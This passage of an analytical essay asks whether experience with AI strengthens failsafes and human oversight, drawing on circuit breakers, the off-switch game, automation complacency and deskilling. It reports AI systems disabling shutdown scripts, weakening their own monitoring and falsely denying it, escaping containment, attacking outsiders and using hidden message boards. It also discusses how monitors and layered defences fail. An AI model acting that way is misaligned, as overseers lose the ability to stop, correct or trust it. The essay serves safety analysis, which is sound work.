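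Under the current American rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13 percent and ends for the day at 20 percent. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7 percent rule stopped trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. The index never fell 13 percent in a day, though it lost 12 percent on March 16.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. It found no significant rush to sell as the index approached a 7 percent decline. This doesn't prove the halts calmed traders, because prices kept falling until March 23, when the Federal Reserve announced unlimited bond purchases.

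China's version did much worse. From January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent, and its loss reached 7 percent about seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, the market closed less than half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute pause. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

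The pause and the closure were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares when trading resumed had to sell immediately or risk being unable to sell until the next day. Traders rushed to sell, which brought on the closure they were trying to avoid. Economists call this a magnet effect. The American thresholds are six points apart, which leaves people more time to reconsider. Chinese share prices had also swung by 5 percent fairly often in 2015, so the rule was likely to stop trading on days that weren't real emergencies.

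This history supports the modest version of the claim, because people improved a failsafe by using it and the mistakes were survivable. China abandoned its rule after four trading days. But the Chinese traders show that a failsafe can change the behaviour of those it is supposed to restrain. An AI system that could predict when its owners would stop it might likewise have reason to hurry, or to prevent them from stopping it.

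### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, asked when an AI would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their model, an AI tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off.

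Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the AI defers to someone who knows whether the action is good, that person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Deferring is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person knows something it doesn't. Nobody has to force it to defer.

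This incentive disappears if the AI is certain. If it is sure the action is good, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and any loss from waiting makes acting better.

Human error also weakens the incentive. Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that the action is good, and let e be the chance that the person makes the wrong decision, either way. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10. Deferring is worth

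10p × (1 − e) − 10(1 − p) × e = 10p − 10e.

Deferring is better than acting only when the person is wrong less often than the AI expects to be (e < 1 − p).

| AI's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the original example, the AI would stop deferring if the person made the wrong decision more than 40 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, an error rate of just over 5 percent is enough.

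Experience can make an AI less willing to defer to its operators because it makes the AI more confident, which counts against the idea that experience makes AI safer. A grid controller might start out 60 percent sure of its plans and be 95 percent sure after ten good years. If its operators make the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, it now has a reason to ignore them. Yudkowsky has similarly objected that an AI has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it can about what they want.

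In the model, it is hard to dispute that an AI that really is right 95 percent of the time should sometimes overrule people who are right 90 percent of the time, but the 95 percent is the AI's own estimate. If it is 95 percent confident in plans that are good only 60 percent of the time, it will act at once and achieve an average of 2, when deferring would have achieved 5. An off switch is most valuable when the AI is confident and wrong, which is also when the AI sees the least reason to respect it. Russell proposes building AI that always remains uncertain about what people want. That would help, but nobody has shown how to guarantee it in a model trained the way current ones are.

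The game also assumes that the AI's goal is to do what is best for the person. If its goal is only a high score on a benchmark, that goal already determines how much finishing is worth, so the person has no useful information to offer. Switching the AI off would only prevent it from getting the score.

### Do models accept shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the models were warned that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. Many models let the shutdown happen, but some, notably OpenAI's o3, often disabled the shutdown program and kept working. In some runs they did so despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

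Researchers disagree about what this shows. It may be an early form of self-preservation. An agent could develop this without fearing death, because it can't finish a task once it is off. Or the models may have received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and followed the wrong one. Researchers at Google DeepMind supported the second explanation. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade replied that in its tests some models still resisted under clearer instructions.

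The remedy depends on why a system resists being stopped. Developers can probably fix confusion about priorities with better instructions and training, but a general tendency to avoid being stopped might reappear in situations they hadn't tested. The cause matters less to an operator in an emergency. A grid controller that disables its off switch to finish balancing the grid is dangerous whether or not it wishes to survive. Operators can't count on having written perfectly clear instructions for a crisis they didn't foresee.

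Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, wrote that it was not yet clear whether or when current training methods would make AI resist shutdown. They suggested keeping other methods in reserve in case that happens. One is to try to build agents that prefer one outcome to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent would care how well it did its job but would not give up anything to run for longer.

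Two cases that OpenAI described in October 2026 raise the same question about motives, this time in real work. Agents doing routine coding tasks inside the company weakened its safety monitoring, and one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). They had treated ordinary instructions as permission. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were only trying too hard to finish their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also reports that the cause is unknown. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not count these among its most severe incidents.

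That judgment is fair if severity means the harm done, but the cases are serious for anyone relying on failsafes. People find out that they need to stop an agent by monitoring it, so an agent that can weaken monitoring during routine work can avoid being stopped without touching the off switch. The false denial is worse, because asking an agent what it changed is one of the easiest ways to investigate.

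Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, a model that followed this code would accept shutdown even when it was certain it was right. The rule about failing tasks also addresses how OpenAI's agents behaved when they couldn't do a task honestly. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. A written rule restrains a model only if training makes the model follow it under pressure, and Palisade's models had also received an instruction to allow shutdown.

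### Defence in depth

Since any one of these failsafes can fail, developers combine them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company does this from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers:

- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend;
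- security and isolation, which limit the files, tools and networks it can reach;
- blocking safeguards, which judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones;
- monitoring and response, which detect odd behaviour so that people can investigate and intervene.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts each model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, so staff can find and close the gaps.

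Research can need stricter controls than public use, partly because the models haven't finished safety training and partly because experiments can be very large. OpenAI mentions 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids.

When employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Isolation then offers less protection, so the company depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring, and watches especially for attempts to send data out. For coding work, employees normally have to use a system called Auto-Review, which checks potentially risky actions and refers them back to the employee. Before public release, OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models. After release, it adds investigations that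 can connect suspicious activity across several accounts.

The September escape shows both the value and the weakness of layered failsafes. The agent went outside its limits, the isolation had a gap and the automatic stop failed, but the monitoring worked and staff eventually ended the run. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the escape route in two independent layers. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company would not resume training the model that escaped and planned a new run with better alignment. OpenAI accepted these delays even though the agent had only questioned a chatbot, which is good evidence for the fourth condition, that people act on what they learn.

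How much protection the layers provide depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose there are five layers and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases, some shared cause defeats every layer at once. The probability becomes

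0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 5 percent,

which is about 5,000 times as high.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

When layers share a cause of failure, adding more after the third reduces risk very little. Halving the chance of that shared cause to 2.5 percent would roughly halve a company's risk, while adding five more layers would barely change it.

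Shared causes of failure are common in machines. On the 737 MAX, for example, one bad sensor set off MCAS and several false warnings together. In AI, the most worrying shared cause is the model itself. A more capable model with the wrong aims might behave well in alignment tests, find gaps in the sandbox and phrase its reasoning so that a monitor passes it. The October cases suggest another shared cause, since agents may be able to change the software that monitors them. Control Room avoids part of this problem because it stops models on the computers that run them and doesn't depend on a stop function in the programs researchers write for each experiment.

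### Which alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai looked for shared causes within a single layer, alignment. They compared seven methods and asked which of seven conditions might make each one fail. Some of the methods need a short explanation:

- AI feedback replaces human ratings of a model's answers with ratings by another AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
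- Debate has two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then adjusts them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the result.

Their table gives roughly this picture.

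| Method | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | Extreme or sudden gains in capability; early deception; emergent misalignment; work that is as hard to judge as to do; dangerous generalisation |
| AI feedback, weak-to-strong training | The same five, and collusion between AIs |
| Debate | The same as AI feedback, except early deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Early deception; dangerous generalisation |
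| Scientist AI | High cost; sudden gains and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | High cost; dangerous generalisation |

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. In dangerous generalisation, a model learns to behave well in training but not in new situations. High cost counts as a failure because companies that fear falling behind may not use an expensive method, however safe it is.

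Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three methods easiest to add to current training, and they share five failure conditions. A company that used all three might think it had three layers of protection when it had something closer to one. Only Scientist AI avoids dangerous generalisation, but nobody has shown that it can compete with ordinary models.

These are Dung and Mai's judgments about the methods, not experimental results, and they call their analysis exploratory. They treat Scientist AI and iterated amplification less favourably in their discussion than in their table. They deliberately left out monitoring and similar controls, which they consider promising because these work so differently from training. Their results therefore show that the alignment layer is probably weaker than a list of its methods suggests, but not that OpenAI's four layers all fail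 together.

Their most useful practical conclusion is that a new safeguard can be worth adding even if it is less reliable than the alternatives, provided it fails in different circumstances. Suppose a company's existing method fails in 10 percent of cases. If the company added a method that failed in only 5 percent, all of them cases where the existing method also fails, both would fail in 5 percent of cases. If it instead added an independent method that failed in 30 percent of cases, both would fail in only 3 percent.

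Dung and Mai think that debate and representation engineering would each make up for most of the other's weaknesses, if developers can get debate to work in practice. Both would still be vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

Tools that read a model's internal activity could also be a useful extra layer before they are reliable enough to use alone. Anthropic uses them in roughly this way. Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on models in use. The team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

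A company could easily spoil a deception detector by also using it for training, because the model might only learn to hide its deception from the detector. Dung and Mai warn that combining representation engineering with training carries this risk. A detector that developers never use for training is more likely to catch what the other safety layers miss.

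## Does growing reliance on AI weaken human control?

Most failsafes depend on people. If the AI controller of a power grid fails, for example, someone has to take the alarm seriously, order a stop and keep the grid running until engineers have repaired the controller. If years of working with AI make people worse at these jobs, experience could make later AI more dangerous.

Engineers ran into this problem long before modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually including emergencies. Someone who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong, but may not have run the process by hand for months. Experienced operators bring a process to a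 new level smoothly, with few adjustments, but those who are out of practice overshoot in both directions and then can't tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

Operators may also not know what the plant is doing when they take over. Before automation, they might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act at once. People are also bad at watching for trouble. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they stop working. In August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, and its operators didn't realise for over an hour. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people.

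Suppose the grid controller fails ten times in its first year, and the operators, who ran the grid themselves until recently, mishandle one takeover in a hundred. The expected number of blackouts is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. Ten years later, the controller fails only once every two years, but the operators mishandle four takeovers in ten, so the expected number is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 a year. Blackouts have doubled even though the controller fails one-twentieth as often. If the operators had become only ten times as likely to mishandle a takeover, blackouts would have halved. So losing skill doesn't automatically make reliance a mistake. The loss matters most in the failures that worry AI safety researchers, when people have to work against the AI or without it.

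Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Ten years after a power grid starts using AI, all its operators may have experience with AI, but after thirty years perhaps none of them will have run a grid without it.

### Approving without reading

People also check automated systems less carefully when they have other things to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found this in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't eliminate the problem, and neither training nor instructions prevented people from following a decision aid when it was wrong. This counts against the claim, which relies on practice to make people better at handling AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes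 a more recent trial in which doctors trained to understand AI's limits were still misled by a model's bad advice.

Anthropic has measured the problem in its own coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users by default to approve each action. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do some coding and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. It compared their decisions with those of an automated check on the same commands.

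| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The table also shows that a person would add little as a second layer. The check alone would have stopped 937 commands, and using both would have stopped 943. The commands that the check missed were also harder for people to catch. The testers stopped 6 of those 116 commands, but would have stopped about 17 if they had caught them at the same rate as the rest.

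These testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic wanted customers to adopt the product it was testing. But Anthropic's data on real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

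People supervise better when they are asked a more interesting question. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Experience also changes how people supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

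Anthropic takes this as a sign that users are actively monitoring agents. They probably are monitoring the quality of the work, but this is weaker evidence that they are monitoring safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who stops an agent for taking too long might not notice one that is quietly copying a password.

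Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default from August 14, 2026. This is a good example of learning from experience, because the company measured a weak safeguard and replaced it with a stronger one. It also means AI now does a safety check that people used to do. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may work if such requests are rare enough for people to read, though even the freshest testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

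### Do doctors lose their skill?

Inattention is easier to reverse than a loss of ability. The best-known evidence that AI causes such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

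According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. One possible explanation is that they got used to waiting for the software to show them where to look. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on.

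The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. It was observational, the patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

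A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
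|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Some of the samples were small, with three of the less experienced doctors doing 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Improvement over time might also have hidden a small loss of skill. But for the experienced doctors, the results make a fall as large as the Polish one look unlikely.

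The two studies can both be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI for a while. A temporary loss would be less of a problem for hospitals than for failsafes. Like the Polish doctors, an operator who takes over from a failed grid controller has been relying on AI until that moment, and won't have a few months to readjust.

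### How organisations get used to danger

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket. NASA had known for years that the seals were getting damaged. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers tried to fix the problem with heat-resistant putty, and because shuttles kept returning safely, the agency came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

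The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Vaughan concluded that managers had not knowingly broken the rules, despite first suspecting that they had. In remarks quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan says that nobody was playing Russian roulette. Engineers' analysis of the damage and the success of the next flight convinced them that it was safe to fly. They accepted a little more erosion each time, in "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

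Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster are consistent with losing a shuttle on as many as one flight in eight. NASA's record was worse than that calculation assumes, because seals had been damaged on earlier flights and people had started to count the damage as evidence of safety rather than danger. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might not work in the cold, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, who by then expected proof that a launch was unsafe.

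The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, as Willison (2025) discusses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and an agent that reads it obeys them. Companies know about the weakness but connect agents to private data anyway, and usually nothing goes wrong. Willison, a software developer, has worried for some time that nobody will care until an attack does spectacular economic damage.

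The way people use Claude Code shows signs of this. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing permissions, almost all of them broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Similarly, AISI's July hacking test went wrong because open internet access had seemed safe enough with earlier models.

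However, people who relax their checks may be right to. If a model has become more reliable, approving every command by hand wastes time, and someone who has learned this will behave just like someone who has been lucky. You can tell them apart by asking whether their evidence would have looked different if the risk had been high. A user who approves commands unread and has had no disaster would probably have seen the same thing if the risk had been high, because disasters are rare either way. Planting a dangerous command and counting how many people approve it gives much better evidence, and NASA had no equivalent test for cold seals.

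### Dependence across a whole society

A society can also understand a danger and still be too late to correct it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British royal commission on the motor car that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Its members could not have been expected to predict suburbs, and once suburbs existed, people needed cars to live in them.

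Gradual deployment is meant to escape Collingridge's dilemma by letting people learn about a technology's harms while it is still easy to change. It works only if they learn faster than they come to depend on the technology. If a grid company needs eight years to discover how its controller behaves in a rare kind of storm, but lays off its manual operators after five, it makes the discovery three years after the controller became harder to change.

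Dependence can grow without anyone making a mistake. Sotala points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that organisations automate work to make it cheaper, faster or better, and that each improvement in AI extends the range of work worth automating. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the scans by 44 percent. A health service would need a very good reason to refuse those gains, but if it accepts them, it may have far fewer people who can read a scan in twenty years.

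AI could gain power this way without having to escape. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, lists reasons why people might hand over power, including competition, desperation and confidence that the AI is safe. Years of good experience produce that confidence. Keeping formal authority may not help people much. Sotala imagines an AI that only advises a company but has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against its advice.

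Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People exercise control visibly through votes and purchases, but their ability to refuse to cooperate backs this up. If AI does the work, they lose that leverage. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

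In this argument, people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because anyone who kept humans in charge would lose out to competitors who didn't. The process also has no obvious accident that people could learn from. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they say that nobody has a concrete plan that would plausibly stop the process.

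The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced, and asked why AI wouldn't be fairly decentralised, with many checks and balances and plenty of human owners. He added that societies seldom unite to rob people, even though a single person already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them. Defenders of the argument answer that it doesn't involve AIs uniting, and that people can own something without controlling it, as someone with a pension owns small parts of hundreds of companies but directs none of them.

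Retired people provide a better objection than Cowen's. Most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most powerful groups of voters. So people can keep political influence after the economy stops needing their labour, at least while the institutions that protect them are strong. The evidence from countries that depend on oil is more mixed. Many have governments that are not very accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that disempowerment is a real danger but not inevitable, and that the institutions people build before they become dependent matter a great deal. Neither comparison is close, though, because retired people and Norwegians live in a world that still needs human workers.

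### What does AI already run?

The claim's first condition is that AI gains control of crucial resources late and in stages. One of those resources is the process of building AI, which is already well on its way to being handed over. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

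People supervised that work, though supervision can mean anything from checking each result to approving requests without reading them. The estimate is rough because it comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. But a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is hard to call late, and it leaves little time to study the effects of one step before the next.

Elsewhere, general-purpose agents had much less control at the start of 2026. Anthropic examined almost a million actions that agents took through its developer interface. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. A person seemed to be involved in 73 percent of the actions, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. This is mostly reassuring, although 0.8 percent is about 8,000 actions. People were less involved in complex tasks (67 percent) than in simple ones (87 percent),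 probably because nobody can approve every step of a very long job.

Simpler automation has controlled parts of grids, markets and weapons for decades. Software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, while people make the larger decisions. Computers place most of the orders on American stock exchanges. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but forgot the eighth, which began sending orders from obsolete code. Staff could see that something was wrong but took 45 minutes to find the problem, and in that time the firm lost about 460 million dollars.

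In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. The crews were formally in control because they could have refused to fire, but they had only seconds to overrule the system.

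None of these systems was an AI agent or had aims of its own, but they show that institutions will give machines control of money and weapons once speed matters enough, perhaps long before they can supervise the machines properly. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that a system must first prove reliable in less critical work didn't prevent this.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore concentrate on what people let an AI do instead of what it might want. They ask three things about any system:

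- its deployment context, meaning what it is for and where it runs, with infrastructure, the military and AI research counting as high-stakes;
- its affordances, meaning what it could affect from there;
- its permissions, meaning which of those things it may do without asking.

An AI that controls a power grid works in a high-stakes context however well it behaves. Its owners could still remove access it doesn't need, such as a connection to the billing system, and require approval before it cuts off a hospital. These steps help whether the AI is misaligned or merely faulty, and the owners can take them without first working out its motives. That is a considerable advantage because tests of models' behaviour have become so hard to interpret.

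Stix and colleagues expect the protection to wear away, however, as competition pushes companies to grant more access. They think society will probably reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI has enough access and ability to cause a catastrophe if something sets it off. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. They give no probabilities, but it is easy to see why staying in that state is risky. If the chance of a trigger were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be

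1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 percent.

The result holds only if the state is permanent. If people can take back access, they can leave that state, or at least make it less dangerous whenever a warning appears.

### Keeping reliance reversible

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and keeping alternatives available. For AI, that could mean practising tasks without it, keeping a manual way to do essential work, and buying from more than one supplier. Some evidence supports each of these measures, but nearly all of it comes from older technology.

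In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring service to everyone within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Security specialists warned afterwards that some American utilities, which were more heavily automated, might have taken longer to recover.

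Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was unrealistic. Airlines use simulators, and since 2013 the FAA has also encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Operators who drill only the physical steps of manual control would therefore not practise the skills most likely to fade.

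No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. Rehearsing against an AI that is working against its operators may be even harder. A company could still test whether its staff are paying attention by planting fake dangerous commands, much as airports project false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. Bainbridge advised against faking computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system, but slightly less trust in AI agents might be an improvement.

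Having several suppliers can help an organisation keep working when one supplier's product fails or is switched off. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Organisations that used other security software kept working. Similarly, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026, a customer that already had a second supplier could have carried on.

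Fallbacks cost money every year and usually seem unnecessary, so they are an obvious thing to cut. A grid company that keeps twenty trained operators will look wasteful beside one that has dismissed them, until it needs them. That is an argument for regulators to require fallbacks, as they already require airlines to retrain their pilots, because a company then can't gain an advantage by dropping its fallbacks.

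A second supplier also protects against some failures much better than others. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders in other companies' models. If most developers train their models in similar ways, a grid company that switches developers may restore power but find that the new model has the same fault.

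## Will there be enough time to learn and act?

A second supplier may keep a power grid running while engineers work out why the first supplier's model failed. The claim's fifth condition is that the engineers finish before developers move on to models that behave differently, because otherwise their findings won't help with later AI.

To learn from a fault, someone has to notice it, find its cause, build a remedy and get the remedy into use. The four cases below show how long that took.

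| Fault | First known case | Someone noticed | Remedy in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on outsiders in AISI's hacking test | July 25, 2026 | July 28 | October 1, for most tests | 10 weeks |
| Hidden message boards among OpenAI's agents | May 2026 | Early July | July 20, with more on August 7 | 2 to 3 months |
| Waymo's cars passing school buses | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 | March 2026, by Waymo's account | About 6 months |
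| MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | Within days | November 2020 | 2 years |

AI developers don't wait that long between models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, followed it with Fable 5.1, and released Fable 5.2 in November, so each version was the newest for two to three months. The two quickest repairs in the table took about as long, and they were the easier kind because they changed the models' surroundings, such as internet access, rather than the models' readiness to cheat. Wijk and colleagues did not publish their account of the OpenAI agents' motives until August 26, and it did not establish how training had produced those motives.

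People learn some lessons in time to use them. Between June and November, Anthropic's models became far less likely to go outside their sandbox, though the models' suspicion that they are being tested makes the improvement hard to interpret. Counting the versions released before people use a lesson somewhat exaggerates the problem, because one version may differ very little from the next, and how much AI has changed by then matters more.

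Passing laws usually takes longer than making repairs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that in the four years to 2026, AI went from hardly being able to write one sensible line of code to doing most of the coding at the leading developers. At the 2026 rate, eight to twelve versions of Fable would be released during a two-year session of the US Congress.

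### When AI builds the next AI

The time between models could get shorter because AI already does much of the work of building AI. In recursive self-improvement, a model writes code and runs experiments that help produce a better model, which then does more of the work on its successor.

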